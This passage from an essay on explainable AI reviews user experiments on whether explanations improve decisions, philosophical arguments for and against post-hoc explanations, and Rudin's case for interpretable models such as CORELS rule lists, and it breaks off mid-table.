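Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between experiments, and removing them left the average almost unchanged. Explanations might therefore substantially help or harm people's decisions in a few settings. Haag looked only at accuracy, so the analysis does not show whether explanations save time or help people learn.

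### Diagnosis with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect people from a faulty model. They asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to judge, from records and chest X-rays, whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to also see image-based explanations with the predictions.

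Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore cannot rule out that explanations undo more than half of the damage or add to it. Clinicians who saw the explanations still did much worse than with no AI. The 1.5-point gap for the standard model is also weak evidence of a benefit, because the two intervals overlap widely.

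The explanations should have made the bias easy to notice. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Jabbour said that the explanations showed the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in patients over 80 as an example of what the model used. The clinicians answered a web survey and were younger than average, so experienced doctors on a ward might do better.

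An experiment in which the model was sound had a similar result. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

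### Random highlights and persuasion

Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Some also saw highlights on the words that LIME rated as important, while others saw highlights on random words. The random highlights are a placebo explanation, since they look like an explanation but contain no information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They found that LIME's highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (7 to 13) and the random ones by 7 (3 to 10).

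Most of the gain therefore did not depend on which words the highlights marked. On this task, unaided people were right only about 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time, so anything that persuaded participants to copy the AI more often would have helped them. Someone who would otherwise guess improves their accuracy by about 7 percentage points by copying the AI in an extra fifth of cases.

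This kind of persuasion is much less useful when the AI is no better than its user. So for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. About 100 crowd workers in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. They earned more for correct answers.

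On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote the explanations.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects offset each other in the averages. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in accuracy on its correct answers makes up for a loss of about five points on its mistakes. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could miss that its doctors had become worse at catching errors.

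The book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on it less.

Written reasons from language models may be no better. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports an experiment in which a model's verdicts on proposals moved evaluators closer to expert opinion, but adding a rationale did not move them any closer.

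### When a wrong answer is cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong advice from an AI when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. On this view, explanations should reduce such mistakes only if they make checking easier.

The researchers tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In a small maze, people can find the exit easily, so the highlight saves little work. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, following a drawn path is far easier than finding one. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") contains the same information but takes more effort to use.

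The results supported the researchers' account. Explanations reduced overreliance, which they define as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, when the explanations made a wrong answer easy to check.

This is the clearest case of explanations working as intended, but it doesn't transfer easily to feature attribution. A drawn path is a proposed solution that anyone can compare with the maze, whereas a heat map on an X-ray gives a doctor no solution to check. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, only about 5% of the participants who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed said they had used them to validate the AI's reasoning.

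Fok and Weld generalize this, arguing that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, pointing out that a summary of how often the model is right can show people when to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any single answer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* provides some evidence that explanations can help indirectly. In two experiments, experts could do a prediction task themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. Verifiability therefore seems to be one way for explanations to help rather than a requirement.

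In a blog discussion, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman objects that the usual definition of overreliance can count a sensible choice as an error. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on some type of case and a doctor 70%, and the doctor can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The doctor's best policy is to accept every answer, but that means accepting every wrong one, so the doctor's overreliance is 100%. The objection matters less for the mazes, where a participant who follows the AI's path can see the mistake.

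### Whether people can learn to use explanations

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. MIT Sloan reports that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues suspected that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, 2025). Only 10 of the 74 studies behind these results had conditions in which participants found out the correct answers.

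Berger and colleagues grouped the results by whether participants got this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

People may well need feedback to learn which explanations signal a mistake. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of explanations. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was correct. People who saw explanations beat both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks, but so did people who saw only the AI's confidence. A result like this would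 support the positive figure even though the explanations added nothing.

### False, useless or merely reassuring

When explanations fail to improve people's decisions, the explanations may have been false. Haag could not test this, because too few experiments reported whether their explanations were valid. A more faithful method could correct false explanations, such as the saliency maps that highlighted a hospital tag even for networks that did not use it. Users would still have to look at the explanation and know what to conclude from it.

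The clinicians still followed the biased model, even though their maps apparently showed its fault correctly. To benefit from the maps, a clinician had to recognize that the highlighted area was irrelevant, infer that the prediction was worthless, and then make the diagnosis without it. More faithful explanations would not have made any of these steps easier. For the beer reviews, the highlights marked words that readers could already see, and even a perfect account of how the model weighed those words would not have shown whether its answer was correct.

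People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. The best evidence is the gain from random highlights. A more faithful method can't fix this, since people respond the same way to explanations with no content. This effect probably didn't mislead the clinicians, who did no worse with explanations of the biased model than without them.

Asking users whether an explanation helped will not separate these causes. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the expert-written explanations useful, against 38% for AI-generated ones of the same kind, but participants were not significantly more accurate with the expert-written ones. This is a reason to be cautious about practitioners' reports that explanations help them. An experiment with a placebo group would be more informative because it would show how much of any gain depends on the explanation's content.

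### The most an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues propose that researchers define the decision an explanation is supposed to improve, and calculate how much room for improvement there is, before they test it on people. The definition consists of the possible actions $a$, the unknown facts $s$, and a score $u(a,s)$ for taking each action given those facts. The researchers then compare two ideal decision-makers. One knows only how common each $s$ is, and the other also makes the best possible use of the information $x$ about each case. Their expected scores are

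$$R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_X=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Bigr].$$

The difference $R_X-R_\varnothing$ is the most that information about individual cases can be worth.

In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Not ordering one scores 0.5 in either case. Suppose half of all patients have a shadow on their scan, and 70% of those have the disease, compared with 10% of the rest. Suppose also that doctors working with the model's prediction notice 80% of the shadows and order a biopsy whenever they notice one.

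| Decision-maker | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, knowing only that 40% of patients have the disease | No biopsies | 0.50 |
| Doctors | $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.5$ | 0.58 |
| Ideal, using the scan | $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5$ | 0.60 |

The scan can raise the doctors' score by 0.10 in total, and they already get 0.08 of that. An explanation that draws attention to the shadows can add at most 0.02, so a gain of 0.01 in a trial would be half of what was possible. If the doctors noticed only half of the shadows, they would score 0.55, and there would be more reason to run the trial.

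Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user, who already makes full use of the case information and the model's prediction, gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it cannot contain any new information. By the same reasoning, the prediction itself has no value to an ideal user who has all of the model's inputs, yet predictions plainly help real people. Explanations can also help people extract information that they would otherwise miss.

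In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends first checking how much the case information could help at best, then how much people's current decisions could still improve, and only then running an experiment. If users know things the model doesn't, such as how a patient looks, the best-case estimate has to include that knowledge too.

Using real hospital records and the same scores for each outcome, Guo and colleagues estimated both the total value and the room for improvement over human decisions at about 0.12, which implies that those decisions added almost no value. But the decisions came from a rule-based program that read radiology reports, so the second figure is probably weak evidence about doctors.

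They also calculated that the explanations in the beer and book experiments contained little information that participants' own decisions lacked, and say their method would have predicted the failure. This is plausible, but low information content alone does not show that an explanation will fail. The random highlights contained no information and still raised accuracy, because people had not been making good use of the AI's prediction. The ceiling is more useful for ruling out unpromising tasks than for choosing between explanations.

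The method also requires agreement on what counts as a good decision. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined an AI that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol in protest. Her expected score would fall, but she would have learned something she had reason to want to know. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases in which the stated decision problem is wrong.

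## The argument that no repair can succeed, and the replies

The experiments on users tested existing explanations, so a defender of XAI can still hope that better ones will help more. Afroogh and colleagues argue that this hope is misplaced because the project contradicts itself. They list 13 problems with XAI. Eleven are observed failures, confusions or false assumptions, such as the belief that people can trust a system only if they understand how it works. The other two are what they call paradoxes, which they think no method can overcome.

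Their argument, however, covers only post-hoc explanations of complex models, such as deep neural networks, and only when the purpose is to help end users decide how far to trust a system. They count doctors and other experts as end users, as well as laypeople, but not developers. They accept that developers can use LIME and SHAP for debugging.

### Too complex to follow or too simple to be true

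One of the paradoxes is a conflict between faithfulness and simplicity. It has four steps:

1. A faithful account of a complex model is itself complex.
2. End users cannot follow such an account.
3. An account they can follow must simplify, which makes it incomplete or false.
4. So no explanation is both faithful and understandable.

Designers do run into this conflict. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which developed explanations for a system that detects fake reviews, calls it the "explanation dilemma". Explanations that closely followed the model's internals risked seeming opaque or arbitrary to users. Those based on human explanations were easier to use but less closely tied to what the model did. Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also cites some mathematical support: proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that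 is both interpretable and faithful can take an impractical amount of computation.

The argument goes wrong between the third step and the fourth. A simple account must leave things out, but it doesn't have to contain anything false. Afroogh and colleagues draw this distinction themselves but still conclude that understandable explanations are "not accurate". A rejected applicant might be told that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. If the model approves the application when run with that income, the statement is short, understandable and true of the model, although it leaves out almost everything the model computes. The paradox does rule out giving a layperson the model's entire reasoning in a form they can follow, but few loan applicants want that.

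A true but partial explanation can still fail to answer the user's question. Afroogh and colleagues cite an example from Cynthia Rudin in which an XAI method gave almost the same explanation for why a photograph of a dog might be labelled "husky" and why it might be labelled "flute". Both explanations may have correctly shown which parts of the image the network used, but a user could not learn from either why the network labelled it "husky". An explanation therefore has to be complete enough to answer a particular question, which is a much weaker requirement than being fully complete.

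### The proxy dilemma

The other paradox concerns proxy models. Afroogh and colleagues call the black box $M_1$ and the proxy that explains it $M_2$. They write $P$ for the set of inadequate proxies, those that are incomplete, unfaithful or both.

A proxy is complete if it represents every part of the black box's computation "in sufficient detail". It is faithful if its internal process approximately matches the black box's.

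Suppose the proxy is in $P$. Its relationship to the black box is then opaque, so users need a third model, $M_3$, to explain that relationship. If $M_3$ is also inadequate, they need a fourth, and so on. If $M_3$ is adequate, it makes all the models interpretable and nobody needs XAI. Suppose instead that the proxy is not in $P$. It then explains the black box completely, which makes the black box interpretable and the proxy superfluous. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that XAI must either require an endless series of models or make itself unnecessary.

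The regress depends on the claim that an incomplete proxy has an opaque relationship to the black box. Often we can describe the relationship by counting how often the two disagree, which doesn't require a third model that would itself need explaining. If a proxy gives the same decision as the black box on 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, its true rate of agreement is probably between 93.5% and 96%.

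Mathematics can sometimes guarantee a limit on a proxy's error. For the earlier example $f = x_1 + x_2^3$, the gradient with respect to $x_2$ at $x_2 = 0.9$ is 2.43, and a straight line with that slope is a proxy for the function near that point. If $x_2$ changes by $d$, the line is wrong by exactly $2.7d^2 + d^3$, which is at most 0.028 for changes of up to 0.1. A user who knew only that the curve's second derivative never exceeded 6 in this range could still limit the error to $6 \times 0.1^2/2 = 0.03$. For a real black box, such a limit is usually unknown and can be hard to find, but this is a technical difficulty that a better method or a smoother model might overcome.

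Afroogh and colleagues could reply that these figures compare outputs, whereas they define faithfulness by internal processes. Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. But someone who wants to know what the black box would decide about another applicant needs only the outputs to agree. For that person, a measured error rate describes the relationship well enough, so the regress does not arise.

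When the proxy eliminates itself, the result looks more like a success than a contradiction. Suppose a lender finds that a network with thousands of weights does nothing more than refuse applicants with an income below £20,000 and two past defaults. The lender can now discard the network and use the rule. Rudin also observed in 2019 that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, but used this to argue for interpretable models. The glossary by Afroogh and colleagues allows for black boxes that are only "temporarily" uninterpretable, so an explanation that makes one readable does not contradict their definitions.

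The definitions also allow a case between these two. If an *approximate* match in *sufficient* detail is enough to keep a proxy out of $P$, a proxy could meet that standard and still be much simpler than the black box. It would not be superfluous, because people could read it, unlike the original. The argument works only if "sufficient" means "total", and then almost every useful model in science would belong in a set like $P$.

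Afroogh and colleagues compare the dilemma to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, so it cannot exist. The dilemma does not produce a contradiction of this kind. A proxy in $P$ may lead to a regress, but this does not imply that it is outside $P$, nor does being outside $P$ imply being in it. At most, the argument presents two unwelcome outcomes, one of them only mildly so. In places, Afroogh and colleagues are more cautious, writing that XAI "might" face a paradox of this type.

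Their glossary also comes close to defining explanations as unfaithful. They reason there that a completely faithful proxy would show that the original was not a black box, so any proxy used in XAI is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". If explanations were unfaithful by definition, no experiment could count in their favour. Allowing for unknown faithfulness makes the claim open to evidence, because tests can reduce that uncertainty. They also treat measures of variable importance as though they were second models with different variables. But a gradient, for instance, is computed from the black box itself and is exact for very small changes in the input.

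The dilemma also proves too much. None of its steps is specific to end users, so if it were sound, it would also count against the LIME and SHAP explanations that Afroogh and colleagues recommend to developers. Something about the end user's situation must explain the difference between end users and developers.

### Whether expert review would help

A possible compromise is to keep the explanations and have experts check them. Afroogh and colleagues reject this, comparing it to working on the walls of a house with a faulty foundation. They argue that more interaction would add layers of interpretation, and that approval of an unfaithful explanation would only create "expert-endorsed misinformation". They also cite Kuro, a system with 90% accuracy that only 10% of users engaged with. This is evidence that a technically good system can fail for social reasons, but it has little to do with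 whether experts can check explanations.

The objection is right about one common kind of review. A radiologist who confirms that the highlighted part of a scan contains a tumour has checked the explanation against the patient's anatomy, but the network may still have based its answer on a hospital tag in the corner. An engineer who edits out the tag and runs the network again checks the explanation against the model. Such tests have problems too, including unrealistic altered images, but passing one requires more than an expert's approval.

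### What the user cannot know

Afroogh and colleagues mention in passing a better argument, taken from Rudin, that explanations are sometimes wrong and the person using one will not necessarily know when. They add that proxies tend to be least accurate near the boundary between two decisions, where people have the most reason to want an explanation.

Knowing the average error rate does not solve this problem. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants above were close to the line between approval and refusal. The proxy could agree with the black box on only 70 of these 100 and on 880 of the other 900. It would then be right 95% of the time overall but wrong about 30% of the borderline applicants. An applicant cannot tell from a single explanation whether it is correct.

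The lender can catch some mistakes by checking whether the proxy and the black box agree about this particular applicant. But both may produce a refusal for different reasons, and an applicant who is told that income mattered most cannot confirm it. A developer can treat the same explanation as a hypothesis and spend a week testing it. This difference is a good reason to treat applicants and developers differently, but it does not come from the proxy dilemma.

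The argument does not apply to explanations that anyone with access to the model can check on the spot, such as the statement about an income of £45,000. Its proponents also need to explain why ignorance about single cases matters more for explanations than for predictions. Afroogh and colleagues are willing to rely on black boxes whose outputs experts have verified, and they compare this to taking acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. Patients who take the drug also don't know in advance whether it will work on that occasion.

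The best answer is that doctors can eventually see whether patients recovered, whereas a feature attribution usually has no later outcome to check it against. The objection is therefore about missing measurements, and it would not apply to any method that came with a reliable estimate of its own error in each case.

### Learning from known falsehoods

The main philosophical defence is that an explanation does not have to be true. Scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions that make a problem manageable. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Some philosophers, called "factivists", hold that real understanding requires true explanations and that idealisations are only useful tools. Their opponents think a false model can itself provide understanding.

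Páez (2020) takes the second view in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He argues that many machine-learning models cannot meet the requirement of truth, and that XAI researchers should aim at understanding and ask which simplified model best suits the people who need it. *Idealization and Explainable AI* defends LIME in a similar way. LIME's linear proxy leaves out features that make little causal difference and highlights the patterns that matter, which helps people without technical training. Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the audience and on what they gain from it.

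Oh adds a condition that he calls bounded factivity. An explanation may depart from the truth if its users know where and how it departs, and if they test what it suggests. He also argues that critics apply a double standard. An interpretable model only approximates the world, so anyone who accepts it should also accept an explanation that approximates a black box. But a person who uses an explained black box relies on two approximations, the model's and the explanation's, rather than the single one in an interpretable model.

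The comparison with science is weaker for end users. Engineers know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns to liquid, so they know when to use something else. Someone who reads a LIME explanation of one loan decision rarely has such a rule. Oh admits that he has not turned "bounded" into measurable criteria. His defence therefore does not solve the end user's problem, which is not knowing about the errors.

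Some idealisations do harm. *SIDEs* (2024), by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, describes a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms and too little on roads, and the assumption was later dropped. The ideal gas law is also false but does no such harm, so falsehood alone cannot explain what was wrong with the nitrogen model.

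This answers Rudin's claim that explanations are bad because they must be wrong, but it doesn't show that existing explanations are good. Sullivan (2024) assessed leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods as idealisations and found them prone to failure, though she suggests remedies. XAI researchers would have to show, for each use of each method, that the method doesn't distort what the user cares about. The nitrogen model might have been acceptable for estimating total pollution, but not for deciding who should cut emissions.

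### A case from diabetes research

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in stained samples of pancreatic tissue and used explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. The explanations drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances under the microscope, controlled for age, sex and body mass index, and found that the islets of diabetic patients were significantly closer to fat cells.

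An explanation prompted this contribution to medicine, but the measurements would have been just as convincing if the explanation had misrepresented the network or if a colleague had suggested the idea. The study supports post-hoc explanations as a source of ideas but gives little evidence that they were faithful. Oh also cites the surprising finding that markers for two other types of islet cell and for nerves predicted diabetes better than markers for the insulin-producing cells, but comparing how well markers predict does not require an explanation method. As he acknowledges, this is a single case. To judge how good explanations are at suggesting ideas, we would need to know how many of their suggestions failed.

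### Evidence that links a model to the world

In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model they do not understand. In Sullivan's view, they are limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of real cities requires evidence that people move for this reason, which studying the model more closely would not provide.

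Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- One predicts diseases from medical records. It probably relies partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so link uncertainty is higher.
- One guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Shown a gay man and a straight man, with five photographs of each, it picked correctly 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose, so link uncertainty is very high.

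Since opacity is the same in all three, Sullivan concludes that it cannot explain why we learn more from one than from another. The argument is persuasive about opacity, but it defends black boxes rather than explanations of them. If what we learn from a model depends mostly on outside evidence, explanations matter less. Sullivan gives them the modest role of revealing that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the snow behind a wolf.

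Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. A network trained on real data already has an empirical link to the world, unlike Schelling's checkerboard. But scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns it finds, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. On this view, the skin-cancer network gives a well-supported description of which moles tend to be cancerous but doesn't explain why.

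### Why a faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish three claims that are easily confused. The first is that a model is reliable, meaning its predictions match what happens. The second is that an explanation is faithful, meaning it matches the model. The third is about how the phenomenon itself works, which is what a scientist usually wants to know. They argue that no amount of reliability and faithfulness is enough to give that knowledge, and present three cases.

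In one study of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The maps were correct, since swapping these markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and nothing in the maps distinguished the markers from signs of disease. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

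Now suppose that the misleading feature is how patients are positioned, and that sick patients are positioned differently in every hospital where anyone can test the model. The model then passes every test. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal whether the model relies on positioning, but collecting more data will never produce such a case. Researchers would have to suspect positioning already in order to create the case on purpose, for example by finding a ward that positions all its patients the same way.

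The last case is a model whose predictions are always correct. Suppose a natural process produces a total by adding the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model computes $n(n+1)/2$. The two totals always agree, and a faithful explanation of the model would include the multiplication. A scientist who concluded that the natural process also involves multiplication would be wrong. Building causal assumptions into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because those assumptions are claims about the phenomenon that need support from outside the model.

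Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about a phenomenon but cannot establish how it works. These hypotheses are worth taking seriously only if they fit existing theory or other evidence, or if someone can test them. This conclusion narrows Oh's 2024 position but does not reverse it. Oh's earlier paper called post-hoc methods "central instruments" for gaining scientific insight, but it also required empirical tests. The conclusion also weakens one argument for replacing post-hoc explanation, because even a perfectly faithful account of a network's internals could not establish how the phenomenon works.

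### Explanations in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by the philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, argues that explanations can help a doctor who has to treat a patient today and cannot run a follow-up study first, even if they don't match how the system reasons. It claims that explanations help doctors better predict how the system will behave, make more accurate decisions together with it, and better justify those decisions.

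For the first benefit, they cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns guarantees, so this result does not conflict with it. For accuracy, they cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who used saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points better at finding lung lesions. These radiologists were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, which is what an explanation should achieve. However, a single good result carries limited weight against the very small average gain in Haag's analysis.

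Hatherley and colleagues also ask why AI explanations should have to meet a higher standard than human ones. Medical experts often give reasons that do not match the mental process behind their judgement, and people rely on those reasons even though they can be biased or create overconfidence. The comparison is partly fair, but a heat map, unlike a colleague, cannot respond to a new objection or be held accountable for the answer.

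They also point out themselves that a good justification may not help someone change a decision. Suppose a manager rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money will not change the decision. Similarly, a plausible medical reason may justify a treatment even if the AI system used something else. But if an unfaithful explanation gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, the applicant may raise her income and be refused again.

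To reduce overreliance, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the system's recommendation. They also want hospitals to tell doctors how the system was trained and where it tends to fail. These measures are sensible, but most would also help a doctor who received no explanation. Hatherley and colleagues call explanations one useful tool rather than a "silver bullet".

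### How much disagreement remains

Much of the dispute disappears when both sides consider the same purpose. Afroogh and colleagues write that attributions can serve as "hypothesis-generating hints" in scientific discovery, which is almost exactly the role Oh and Jin defend. Both teams deny that an explanation of a model is, by itself, an explanation of the world.

The two sides hardly address each other's points about the refused applicant. Oh's defence covers only scientific uses, and the other defence covers medicine. Neither supports giving an applicant an approximate reason for a decision, and the example of the manager counts against doing so. The applicant needs a statement that is true of the lender's model, such as a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model on it.

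Afroogh and colleagues think that explanations encourage misplaced trust and that experts should verify the system's outputs instead, while Hatherley and colleagues think explanations should be among the aids doctors use. Who is right depends on whether explanations help doctors tell correct predictions from wrong ones, not on the proxy dilemma or on whether understanding requires truth. The answer may vary from task to task. Explanations had little to add for the beer and book reviews, but Guo and colleagues calculated that they had substantial theoretical value for spotting fake hotel reviews.

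The most useful experiment would give doctors explanations already known to be right or wrong about the model. If doctors did equally well with both, the benefit would not come from faithfulness. If they did worse with the wrong ones and could not tell which were wrong, the objection about the moment of use would be correct for that task, and hospitals would need a way to detect bad explanations before showing them to anyone.

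## Models built to be explained

A hospital that cannot detect bad explanations could choose a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. She claims that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong, and that on many problems a simple model predicts just as well, so nobody has to rely on such explanations.

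### A secret score and a public rule

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the risk-scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model and accused COMPAS of depending on race, even after controlling for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race could have improved the linear model's fit only by compensating for a nonlinear effect of another variable, such as age. A model that approximates a black box can therefore predict its output well while using different features.

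Her alternative comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. Using data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
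4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list and COMPAS had similar true and false positive rates. Anyone can apply the list by hand, and it leaves less room for mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If 1% of answers contain a typing error, about 73% of people would have at least one error in their COMPAS record, compared with 3% for a model that needs three answers.

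However, COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The example is good evidence that a secret model is sometimes no better than a public one, but it is weak evidence on whether a short rule can match a deep neural network.

DARPA's call for proposals had drawn the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a smooth curve that was not based on data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between readable and black-box models. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each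 other on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

Simple models can take more work to find. CORELS looks for the rule list $f$ that minimizes

$$\text{error rate}(f)+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It solved the Florida problem exactly in under a minute.

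Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. These reports would also provide evidence needed to support her argument. She has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but this is one researcher's experience, mainly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

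### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate. Finite data cannot single out one best model. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the set is large and varied, a simpler function can probably approximate some of its models, so a simple, accurate model probably exists. Having many good models makes feature rankings unstable, but it also gives a developer more freedom to choose one that people can read.

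Rudin presents this as a theory that still needs confirmation. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same table of data. But a large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee a simple model. Retraining an image classifier also gives many different networks of similar accuracy, and nobody has found a short rule about pixels among them. The difference is probably that people have already chosen meaningful columns for a table of loan applications, such as income and past defaults, while an image classifier has to construct its own features from pixels.

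For images, Rudin therefore proposes a different kind of interpretable model, the prototype network. It stores parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and compares parts of a new photograph with them. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. The similarities determine the answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But a deep network still computes them, and a user who learns that two heads are similar does not learn whether the network compared their colour, their shape or the background.

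### Reading an additive model

The winning credit model was an additive model. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the usual form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\cdots+f_n(x_n)$$

where each $f_i$ is a curve or a table of points that people can inspect, and $\beta_0$ is a constant.

Rudin's paper includes a small example, a scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of release. The score starts at −1. It goes up by 1 for people released at ages 18 to 24, goes down by 1 for those released at 40 or over, and doesn't change for ages in between. Having at least two prior arrests adds 1. The other terms are zero for someone with exactly two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance.

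| Age at release | Constant | Age | Prior arrests | Total | Risk |
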